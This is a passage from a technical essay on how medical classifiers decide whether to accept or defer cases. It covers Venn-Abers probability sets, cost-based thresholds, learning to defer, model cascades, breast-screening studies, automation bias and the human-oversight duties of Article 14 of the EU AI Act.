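The case for merging rests on expected cost. If the true accuracy is 0.66, accepting costs 680, which is 80 more than the procedure. If it is 0.86, accepting costs 280, which saves 320. Always choosing the pessimistic figure gives up the larger saving to avoid the smaller loss. Merged values have also been fairly well calibrated in practice, though no theorem guarantees it. In *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors*, four language models had an average gap between stated probability and observed frequency of 6% to 7.5% on a large set of question pairs. Merged Venn-Abers values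 cut the gap to about 0.5%. On three smaller datasets, it fell from 4–13% to 2–3.5%. These figures are averages over the whole range of probabilities, but a threshold depends on the calibration near it.

The cautious rule accepts a prediction only when both members of the set clear the threshold, so acceptance doesn't depend on which one is calibrated. As the counterexample to Proposition 1 showed, this still doesn't guarantee the accuracy of accepted predictions. The rule is also safer when errors in a sparse category tend to occur together. If a new scanner creates such a category and the optimistic figure is wrong, it is wrong for every patient in the category, and a cost calculation that treats the cases as independent understates the harm.

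For a hospital with an acceptance threshold above 0.9, using the lower probability is simpler and has almost no downside. Where review is expensive and thresholds are near 0.7, abstentions become expensive too, so it is worth testing the merged probability against the lower one on held-out cases.

### Separate thresholds for unequal errors

A missed disease usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so the two labels need different thresholds. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* gives the example of a spam filter that moves a message to the spam folder if the probability of spam is above, say, 0.95, refers messages in a middle band to the user, and leaves the rest alone.

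Suppose a missed disease costs 10,000, a false alarm 1,000 and a review 50, and let p now be the probability of disease. The label "healthy" has an expected cost of 10,000p, and the label "disease" has an expected cost of 1,000(1 − p). With a perfect reviewer, the system should accept "healthy" when p is below 0.005, accept "disease" when p is above 0.95, and send everyone else for review.

Real reviewers also make both kinds of error. If they miss 4% of diseased patients and raise a false alarm for 2% of healthy ones, a review costs

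50 + 0.04 × 10,000p + 0.02 × 1,000(1 − p) = 70 + 380p.

| Probability of disease | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of "disease" | Cost of review | Cheapest with a perfect reviewer | Cheapest with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 20 | 998 | 71 | healthy | healthy |
| 0.02 | 200 | 980 | 78 | review | review |
| 0.30 | 3,000 | 700 | 184 | review | review |
| 0.70 | 7,000 | 300 | 336 | review | disease |
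| 0.97 | 9,700 | 30 | 439 | disease | disease |

The threshold for "healthy" rises slightly, from 0.005 to 0.0073. The threshold for "disease" falls from 0.95 to 0.674, because a reviewer who misses 4% of diseased patients makes review risky for someone who is probably ill. A patient with a 0.70 probability of disease is better off if the system raises the alarm without review.

With a probability set, the cautious version accepts "healthy" only if the larger probability of disease is below 0.0073, and "disease" only if the smaller one is above 0.674. In a category where all n past patients were healthy, the larger probability is 1/(n + 1), so the system needs at least 137 such patients before it can accept anyone as healthy. *Confident Predictability* called a prediction confident for a patient whose estimated probability of cancer was 0 with an upper limit of 0.226, and judged that the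 physician could rule out further tests for the near future. With the costs above, that upper limit is about 30 times the threshold for accepting "healthy".

Some developers set two thresholds without using costs. *Exploiting time series of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 to detect grassland mowing events* describes a system that uses satellite data to tell whether a field has been mown. The developers choose what share of mown fields the system should label "mown", then set the upper threshold so that this share of mown validation fields has a probability at or above it. They set the lower threshold in the same way from unmown fields, and experts can check fields whose probability falls between the two thresholds. This controls the share of each class that is labelled correctly, but not the share of "mown" labels that are correct.

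### Reading the curve of accuracy against acceptance

A curve of accuracy against acceptance rate shows how accurate the classifier would have been on a set of labelled cases at each threshold, and what share it would have accepted. The developer ranks the cases by lower Venn probability, accepts them from highest to lowest, and plots the accuracy on the cases accepted so far against the share accepted. The invented example below has 1,000 validation cases, an error cost of 2,000 and a full review cost of 110.

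| Threshold | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Accuracy among accepted | Accuracy of newly accepted cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all | 0 | 0 | undefined | – | 110,000 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 70,000 |
| 0.97 | 600 | 6 | 99.0% | 98% | 56,000 |
| 0.945 | 700 | 10 | 98.6% | 96% | 53,000 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 18 | 97.8% | 92% | 58,000 |
| Accept all | 1,000 | 70 | 93.0% | 74% | 140,000 |

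The total cost is lowest at a threshold of 0.945, as Chow's rule predicts. The usual curve plots only the fourth column, which can lead a hospital to accept too many cases. At a threshold of 0.90, accuracy among accepted cases is still 97.8%, well above 94.5%, but the classifier was right on only 92% of the last 100 cases accepted to reach that threshold. Accepting those 100 cases cost 16,000 in errors and saved 11,000 in reviews.

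A limit on the average error rate has the same weakness. *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, a conformal method for medical models that selects patients for immediate action while controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected patients whose predictions are wrong. Such a limit suits a hospital with a fixed error budget. But because it applies to the average, very safe cases can offset risky ones that would have cost less to review than to act on.

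The curve also shows whether the score is useful for rejection, because random rejection gives a flat line on average. *Continuous noninvasive blood gas estimation in critically ill pediatric patients* compared its uncertainty score with random abstention at the same rate and found that only the score improved accuracy. The developers chose the threshold by weighing performance against the abstention rate on the data used to build the model.

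*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Classification of Adamantinomatous Craniopharyngioma from Preoperative MRI*, a study of brain tumours, tested rejecting cases in which the two classes had similar average probabilities. A stricter threshold reduced the number of predictions without improving performance, although the spread of the probabilities did carry information. The test set had only 33 patients, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

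### Fixing the threshold before the final test

The point that looks best on such a curve may do so only by chance. In the example above, the 100 cases between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.945 have a true error rate of 8%. About 18% of such samples would contain five or fewer errors, and a threshold of 0.90 would then appear to have a lower cost than 0.945.

The developer should fix the threshold, the costs and the treatment of prediction sets that straddle it on validation data, and use the final test cases only once. If the developer moves the threshold after a disappointing result, those cases have become validation data, and the new threshold needs a fresh test. When data are scarce, the developer can instead use the bounds that correct for trying several thresholds. Setting the threshold by Chow's rule requires no search, which removes one source of luck, but the developer must still test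 whether the probabilities around the threshold are calibrated.

### Studies that use Venn-Abers probabilities in decisions

Very few published studies use Venn-Abers probabilities to decide whether to accept or defer individual cases, and the clearest medical example is small. In *Uncertainty quantification for improving radiomic-based models in radiation pneumonitis prediction*, Puttanawarut, Wabina and Sirirutbunkajorn (2024) tried to predict lung inflammation after radiotherapy in 101 patients with oesophageal cancer. They trained four models on features of the scans and the radiation dose, leaving out one patient at a time for testing, and repeated the training on 100 resampled datasets. They kept only predictions with a certainty of at least 0.8 or 0.9, where the minimum possible is 0.5.

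Each entry in the table gives the acceptance rate at 0.8, followed by the AUROC among accepted cases. The AUROC is the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Uncalibrated | Venn-Abers | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15%, 0.71 | 47%, 0.50 | 36%, 0.75 |
| Support vector machine | 44%, 0.61 | 60%, 0.53 | 30%, 0.65 |
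| XGBoost | 49%, 0.64 | 54%, 0.58 | 13%, 0.71 |
| Random forest | 19%, 0.59 | 60%, 0.55 | 4%, 0.64 |

For all four models, Venn-Abers accepted more cases than the uncalibrated version but ranked them worse. This is discouraging, but it doesn't settle whether Venn-Abers is a good basis for acceptance. The methods accepted very different shares of patients, so a comparison at equal acceptance rates would have been fairer. AUROC also doesn't measure how often accepted predictions are right. If nearly all the accepted patients had the same predicted class, for example, accuracy could be high with an AUROC of 0.5. Venn-Abers gives many patients identical probabilities, which limits how well it can rank them. The study also appears to have used one merged probability per patient instead of testing the lower value.

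The published significance tests add little because they compare results across the 100 resampled training runs. They measure how much the results vary with resampling but not the uncertainty from having only 101 patients.

More recent work uses the width of the Venn-Abers set without accepting or deferring. Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE Conformal Prediction*, studied 631 hospital admissions of people with Parkinson's disease. One model predicts whether a patient's medication needs to change, and a second predicts the size of the change. If u is the width of the patient's Venn-Abers set from the first model and ū is the average width, the method multiplies the prediction interval for the dose by

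1 + β × (u/ū − 1).

With β = 0.5, a patient whose set is twice as wide as average gets a dose interval 1.5 times as wide as an average patient's. The researchers aimed for intervals that contain the true dose change 80% of the time. For the patients with the narrowest Venn-Abers sets, the dose intervals were 38.9% narrower than standard conformal ones. The main evaluation included only patients who actually needed a dose change, which a doctor wouldn't know beforehand, but an appendix repeats the evaluation for patients the model selected.

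The study motivates its method with the example of a patient whose medication has a 55% chance of needing a change. But such a patient can have a very narrow Venn-Abers set if there are many similar past cases, and the formula would then shrink the dose interval. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), a driving study, also treats a narrow Venn-Abers interval as a sign of confidence about the label, though it notes that the validity guarantee doesn't strictly apply to its setting. In both cases, where the set lies between 0 and 1 matters at least as much as how wide it is.

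*Venn-Abers predictors for improved compound iterative screening in drug discovery* (2018) used the method to decide how many compounds to test in each round to get a desired number of active ones. Calibrated probabilities suit this task because their sum is the expected number of active compounds. If 200 compounds each have a 0.25 probability of being active, a chemist can expect about 50 hits. Errors on single compounds are more acceptable here than in diagnosis because the decision is about the whole batch.

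Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, trained a neural network on 12,665 molecules to predict which ones block an enzyme that helps the body break down drugs. They built a decision tree to imitate the network and attached a Venn-Abers interval to each branch. They suggest that chemists could drop molecules with a positive prediction if the prediction or its logic is uncertain. But the interval gives the probability that the tree agrees with the network, and the network was right only 76.4% of the time. A branch with an interval of {0.95, 0.96} matches the network closely but may still misclassify the molecule.

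Two other studies use Venn-Abers only to supply probabilities. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* uses it to estimate the probability that a match in a protein search is correct. *SURGE-ahead postoperative delirium prediction* uses it to recalibrate a model that predicts confusion after surgery for a new group of patients.

Conformal methods have more examples of an explicit "I don't know". Abdulai, Storm and Ehrlich (2025), in *I don't know*, developed one for emergency triage using 560,486 adult visits. Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, come closest to the three-way rule for a probability set. Their system uses motion and door sensors in the homes of older people, and the data cover 117 days in eight homes, 56 of them with an infection. It reports an infection if the whole interval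 lies at or above 0.5, reports none if the whole interval lies below 0.5, and otherwise usually answers "I don't know" and leaves the case to a nurse. (It can still give a definite answer if enough of the probability lies on one side.)

They report that the system found a larger share of the infections among the days it classified (higher recall) than the baselines did, and that it abstained less often than a simpler interval method. But each test set held only about 12 days, and the guarantee applies to a label recoded as 0.25 for no infection and 0.75 for infection, not to the probability of infection. The cut-off of 0.5 treats a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed infection were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even point between the two labels would be an infection probability of 0.1, and many days the system marks "no infection" might need a nurse's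 visit.

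## Escalating rejected cases to people, further tests or stronger models

When a classifier rejects a case, someone or something else has to decide it. The Venn-ADMIT rule rejected about three-quarters of the cases in the main protein test, so a hospital that rejected a similar share would have to decide most cases without the classifier. The hospital's overall error rate would depend more on how well it handles the rejected cases than on the accuracy of the accepted predictions.

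### Where a rejected case can go

| Destination | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | The data contain the answer, but few people can read it | Long waits, because specialists are scarce |
| Second reader | Ordinary readers can usually decide, but sometimes slip | At least double the reading time |
| Further test | The existing data can't settle the question | Cost, delay and sometimes risk to the patient |
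| Stronger model | There are many cases, and the model has a good record on this kind | It may fail on the same inputs |
| Safe default | Something must happen before anyone can review the case | Usually safe in only one direction |

A specialist and a further test solve different problems. A specialist may recognise a rare cancer on a slide that most pathologists have never seen. But if the sample is too small to show whether a growth has spread, the specialist has to guess too, so the patient needs another biopsy.

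A safe default is an action that limits harm until someone can decide. A benefits agency can keep paying a claimant whose case the system rejected, because recovering an overpayment is easier than undoing an eviction. Medicine has fewer safe defaults. A screening programme could guard against missed cancers by recalling every woman whose mammogram the system didn't mark as normal. But *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study, the system marked only 57% of examinations as normal. This default would recall the other 43% of women, while the radiologists recalled about 4%.

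### Letting the reason for rejection choose the route

A system that records why it rejected a case can use the reason to choose a destination.

| Sign | Likely reason | First route to try |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels, many similar past cases | The classes look alike in these data | A test that separates those classes |
| One label, low and narrow probability set | The model is often wrong on such cases | A reader or model with a better record on them |
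| Far from all training data | Unfamiliar input | A check of the image and scanner, then a specialist |
| Wide probability set or sparse band | Too few similar past cases | A reader, whose confirmed answer joins the calibration set |

For an unfamiliar input, the technical check comes first because it is quick. A technician can spot an unfocused slide in seconds and scan it again, while a specialist might spend ten minutes on it and learn nothing. A stronger model trained on similar data is a risky choice, since the input may be just as unfamiliar to it.

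The reasons for rejection are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. Under the Venn-ADMIT rule, a label set of {benign, cancer} can mean that the slide is ambiguous, that the model is weak on such slides, or that the hospital has too little data. The system should therefore pass on the number of calibration cases and the model's accuracy on them, along with the label set.

Schmaltz proposes using the SDM signals to decide when to run more computation, look up documents, call another model or ask a person. Distance from the training data is a more direct sign that an input lies outside the training distribution than a match count of 0, which he also treats as a sign of this. The match count can be 0 because the model makes mistakes on similar training examples. In the ordinary protein validation data, 22% of the residues had a match count of 0, and such mistakes are the more likely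 explanation for many of them.

### Workload and errors across the whole system

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases a month, and its classifier accepts 24% of them with 96% accuracy, as Venn-ADMIT did on the protein test. It accepts 2,400 cases and gets 96 wrong. The other 7,600 go to reviewers, who need about 633 hours at five minutes per case. If the reviewers get 10% of these wrong, they add 760 errors, for a total of 856, or about 8.6% of all cases.

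In general, with acceptance rate a, error rate e among accepted cases and reviewer error rate r on the rejected cases,

total error rate = a × e + (1 − a) × r.

Here the reviewers make 89% of the errors. Cutting their error rate from 10% to 9% would prevent 76 errors a month, compared with 48 from halving the classifier's error rate.

The next table compares this plan with some alternatives. The review times and reviewer error rates are invented.

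| Arrangement | Minutes per reviewed case | Error rate on reviewed cases | Review hours | Total errors | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review every case | 5 | 10% | 833 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| Classifier plus review | 5 | 10% | 633 | 856 | 8.6% |
| The same, with hurried reviewers | 3 | 15% | 380 | 1,236 | 12.4% |
| The same, with very hurried reviewers | 2 | 25% | 253 | 1,996 | 20.0% |
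| Two readers, and a third if they disagree | 10.9 | 2.8% | 1,381 | 309 | 3.1% |

The comparison between the first two rows overstates the classifier's benefit because it uses the same reviewer error rate for easy and hard cases. If reviewers get 10% of all cases wrong but only 4% of the easy ones, their error rate on the other 7,600 must be 11.9%. The classifier then saves 200 hours of work, but the total is 1,000 errors with or without it.

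The 2.8% error rate in the last row is also optimistic, because the calculation assumes two classes and readers who err independently. A slide that is hard for one reader is probably hard for the others, so the real error rate would be higher.

Queues put pressure on reviewers to hurry. If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work, the hospital needs 5.3 reviewers. Five reviewers can read only 7,200 cases a month, so the backlog grows by 400 a month. After six months, 2,400 patients are waiting, and the reviewers need about ten days to clear the queue ahead of a new case.

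Delays appear even when the staff can cover the average workload. For a single reviewer, if cases arrive at random and review times vary a good deal, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time,

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that the cases take up. With five-minute reviews, the average wait is 20 minutes at u = 0.80, 45 minutes at 0.90 and over eight hours at 0.99. A reviewer who is never idle may look efficient on a budget sheet, but patients pay for it in waiting time.

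A distribution shift increases the review workload. If a new scanner cuts the acceptance rate from 24% to 12%, reviewers have 8,800 cases to read and need 733 hours. They get the extra work just when the slides look unfamiliar to them too. Lowering the acceptance threshold to shorten the queue would let the classifier act on cases the hospital had decided were too risky. It is safer to arrange extra readers beforehand and put the most urgent cases first. A probability set can help with the ordering, since a rejected case with a 0.60 probability of cancer should usually come before one with a 0.05 probability.

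### Learning to defer

A rule that rejects every case with a low probability ignores whether the reviewer would do better. Learning to defer takes the reviewer's errors into account as well as the classifier's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count an error whenever the system keeps a case and the model is wrong, or passes it on and the expert is wrong. The fewest errors result from deferring a case x when

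P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's predicted class is right | x).

This is like the cost threshold from the last section, except that the reviewer's error rate varies from case to case and review itself adds no cost. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a fixed cost β for consulting the expert, so the total cost of deferring is α + β if the expert is wrong and β if the expert is right.

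The table compares this rule with a threshold of 0.90 on the model's probability. The figures are invented, with 1,000 cases of each kind, α = 1 and β = 0.02.

| Kind of slide | Model right | Reviewer right | Plain threshold | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 97% | 98% | model | model |
| Atypical | 80% | 95% | reviewer | reviewer |
| Blurred | 80% | 70% | reviewer | model |
| Benign look-alike | 92% | 99% | model | reviewer |

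Both rules send 2,000 slides to the reviewer, but the plain threshold results in 460 errors, while learning to defer results in 290. The threshold wastes the reviewer's time on blurred slides and doesn't send the look-alikes, on which the model is fairly good but the reviewer is nearly perfect.

The blurred slides also show why learning to defer can't replace a reliability requirement. The model gets one in five of them wrong, but the deferral rule still lets it decide them because the reviewer does even worse. A hospital that requires 90% reliability should send these patients for a new scan. It could use the Venn threshold to decide which predictions may take effect, then compare reviewers, models and tests to decide where to send the rest.

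To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag give the network one extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary classes. For a training case with true class y, the loss is

−log p(y) − [expert was right] × log p(defer),

where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The network thus gets credit for choosing "defer" only on cases the expert got right. Suppose a slide has a 0.7 probability of cancer and a 0.3 probability of being benign, and the expert is right about such slides 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the three outputs are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.37 for "cancer", 0.16 for "benign" and 0.47 for "defer". The largest is "defer", so the system passes the slide on. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, provided that the network is flexible enough and has enough data.

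A simpler method trains one model to classify and another to predict when the expert will be right, then compares their confidence. With unlimited data and flexible models, this also leads to the best rule. But if the classifier has limited capacity, training it separately uses some of that capacity on cases the expert could handle. Joint training can focus it on cases the expert tends to get wrong. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated expert who knew five of the classes and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was 70% accurate and the separately trained one 62%.

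Another test simulated the expert using real people's labels of the same kind of photograph. Joint training raised the whole system's accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%, but it more than doubled the share of images sent to the expert, from 21% to 48%.

The same study shows that combining a classifier with a fair expert can produce an unfair system. It tested systems that flag hateful or offensive tweets and measured the gap in false-alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.45 for the system that compared their confidence. Joint training didn't significantly reduce the combined system's gap. A hospital therefore has to check the combined decisions for each group, even if it has already checked the model and the reviewers separately.

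*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds an estimate of diagnostic uncertainty to learning to defer. When detecting fluid around the lung on chest X-rays, the method deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% without the estimate. Both versions reached an F1 score of 0.96, which combines the share of sick patients found with the share of alarms that are right. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system that combines a model, which is better at recognising early liver scarring, with radiologists, who are better at recognising cirrhosis. On its test sets, the system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

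All these methods need the reviewers' past decisions and the right answers for those cases. They can go out of date when the reviewers change. A hospital can get part of the benefit more simply by counting how often its reviewers were right in each Venn category. If they were right about 380 of 400 rejected cases in one category and 290 of 400 in another, cases in the second category probably need a specialist or a further test.

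### Passing cases to a stronger model

A stronger model can reduce reviewers' workload without improving overall accuracy. In the example with 7,600 rejected cases, suppose a second model accepts half of them with 95% accuracy. It makes 190 errors, and the reviewers' workload falls from 633 hours to 317. The remaining 3,800 cases are probably the hardest, so the reviewers' error rate on them might rise from 10% to 15%, which means 570 errors. The total is then 96 + 190 + 570 = 856 errors, the same as before.

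The second model needs its own threshold, calibrated on cases that the first model rejected. Suppose the hospital requires 90% accuracy, and the second model is right on 98% of the cases the first accepts but only 88% of those the first rejects. Its accuracy over all 10,000 cases is just over 90%, so it would seem accurate enough to act alone, but it will receive only the rejected cases.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a chain of this kind from language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The cheapest model, Mistral-7B, judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If no model is confident enough, the system abstains. For a single model, the guarantee is

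P(the model agrees with people | it accepts the case) ≥ 1 − α,

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. To get it, they choose the threshold by fixed sequence testing, with an exact binomial bound on the error rate among accepted cases. They extend the method to the whole chain by calibrating a threshold for each model.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leads to more abstentions. The models' own probabilities were far too high, even for GPT-4. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt each model up to five times with different examples of human preferences and average the probabilities. On one benchmark, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 22 to 10 percentage points.

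They tested the chain on real conversations with chatbots, using 500 calibration cases, a target of 85% agreement and δ = 0.10. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chain met the target in 91% of runs and accepted 63% of cases on average. GPT-4 judged only 17.5% of the accepted cases. GPT-4 alone never met the target without abstaining. When it abstained below a threshold chosen by observed accuracy alone, with no allowance for chance, it met the target in 54% of runs.

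The models are old by 2026 standards, but the calibration method doesn't depend on which models the chain uses. The method assumes that calibration cases and new cases come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues also tested the chain on answers from chatbots not represented in the calibration set, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. This is encouraging, but a new scanner may change the data much more than a new chatbot does.

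The chain left 37% of the cases undecided, and people found such cases harder too. In a sample of the conversations, at a stricter target, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on abstained cases, compared with 90% on accepted ones. Sending an abstained case to one more person may therefore only add another opinion. The guarantee also covers agreement with people, not correctness. A system calibrated on radiologists' readings would repeat their mistakes, so a hospital should calibrate on confirmed diagnoses where it can.

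### Evidence from breast screening

The largest studies of how to divide cases between models and readers are in breast screening, but none of them tested a Venn predictor. Google DeepMind (2023) presented CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to a clinician. In a simulation on past cases from a large British mammography dataset, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25%. Google DeepMind calls the medical settings hypothetical. No radiologist received a deferred case from CoDoC, so the study couldn't measure how a deferral changes a reader's behaviour.

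PRAIM studied AI software in everyday use. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 German sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and each could choose whether to use the software. It marked very unsuspicious examinations as normal and left most of the others untagged. If a radiologist called an examination normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look.

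| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After statistical adjustment, AI-supported reading found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without more recalls. Before adjustment, the gain in detection was much smaller and there were clearly more recalls. Some radiologists read the examinations marked "normal" in the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, so the two groups of women were not comparable. The researchers had to change their analysis plan during the study to correct for this. Their checks support the adjusted result, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

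Radiologists still read every examination in PRAIM, so the study didn't test letting the software's decisions take effect alone. The researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations marked normal. Reading work would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. But this calculation counts only cancers that screening found, so it omits any that both the software and the radiologists missed. Finding many of those will take two to three years of follow-up.

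The PRAIM paper also summarises two other prospective studies. MASAI, a randomised trial, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination. Cancer detection was 20% higher (confidence interval 0% to 50%), and the recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. ScreenTrustCAD added an AI reading to the usual readings of each examination. AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. MASAI is the closest of these studies to a real test of escalation, because the AI result determined whether a second radiologist read the examination, although every examination still had at least one human reader.

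*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system in Britain. On 115,973 past examinations, the system detected 54% of the cancers and the first human reader 44%, counting cancers that appeared within 39 months. In a simulation where AI replaced the second reader, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care. They found a distribution shift and concluded that the threshold needed recalibration. Before deployment, a silent trial like this can show how many cases reviewers will receive.

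### What reviewers should see

In experiments, what people are told about the AI affects how accurately they decide deferred cases, although simulations usually assume that they decide as they would have without it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether wildlife-camera images contained an animal. Each participant saw 80 images that a selective system had deferred. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message. It rose to 61.9% when participants were told only that the system had deferred, perhaps because they looked harder. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average.

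The prediction did harm because participants followed it too often when it was wrong. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stay the same, showing the prediction breaks even when the model is right on

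8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 63%

of the deferred cases. In the full set of deferred images, the model was right on 58%, so hiding its prediction was still the better choice. But Venn-ADMIT's rejected predictions on the main protein test were right about 71% of the time, and showing predictions like those might help on average. A hospital should test this with its own reviewers, because trained clinicians may respond differently from online volunteers, and Bondi and colleagues themselves doubt that the result carries over to other settings.

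The experiment also suggests that the 10% reviewer error in the worked example may be optimistic. Volunteers who labelled the whole image collection were individually about 96% accurate, whereas the participants barely beat chance on the deferred images. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people and the selection of images made the task harder than usual. Still, the same images are often hard for both people and models. Without seeing the model's predictions, participants were right 66% of the time on images it got right and 51% of the time on images it got wrong.

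*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 259 clinicians at hospitals in nine US states. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute breathing failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They did three cases without AI, then six with it. In those six, half of the clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the other half, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead.

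The table gives results for the conditions whose predictions the system would withhold.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction, nearly always wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 42% of the needed ones, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions.

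Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests experience helps, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to separate these factors. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue may explain part of the differences. Jabbour and colleagues also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

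Neither experiment settles what to display, but together they give a hospital reason to hide the rejected prediction at first and to measure missed disease separately from false alarms. A system that defers on one condition should ask the reviewer for an explicit yes or no on it, so that a missing answer isn't read as a negative finding. It can show the model's prediction after the reviewer has recorded an answer, as PRAIM's safety net did. Radiologists saw 2,233 of the safety net's alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected more than half of the alerts, so they weren't accepting them automatically, but nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

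The "normal" tags in PRAIM are a harder case, because radiologists saw them before reading. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group. Automation bias could explain the difference, but so could chance or the way radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. In both groups, they sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference, which suggests that they still raised concerns despite the tag.

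### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
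- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess eligibility for public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a product covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices.

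Article 14 doesn't specify which cases a system must escalate, set an accuracy threshold, or mention Venn or conformal prediction. It also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. A hospital could therefore let a classifier act on accepted predictions, but someone would still have to monitor those decisions and be able to reverse them. Reviewing only the rejected cases doesn't meet that duty, but the audits of accepted cases described earlier would help to meet it.

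The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with two minutes per case and a growing backlog may have the authority to override the system but too little time to judge when to do so.

Article 14 sets a specific review procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people by their faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control.
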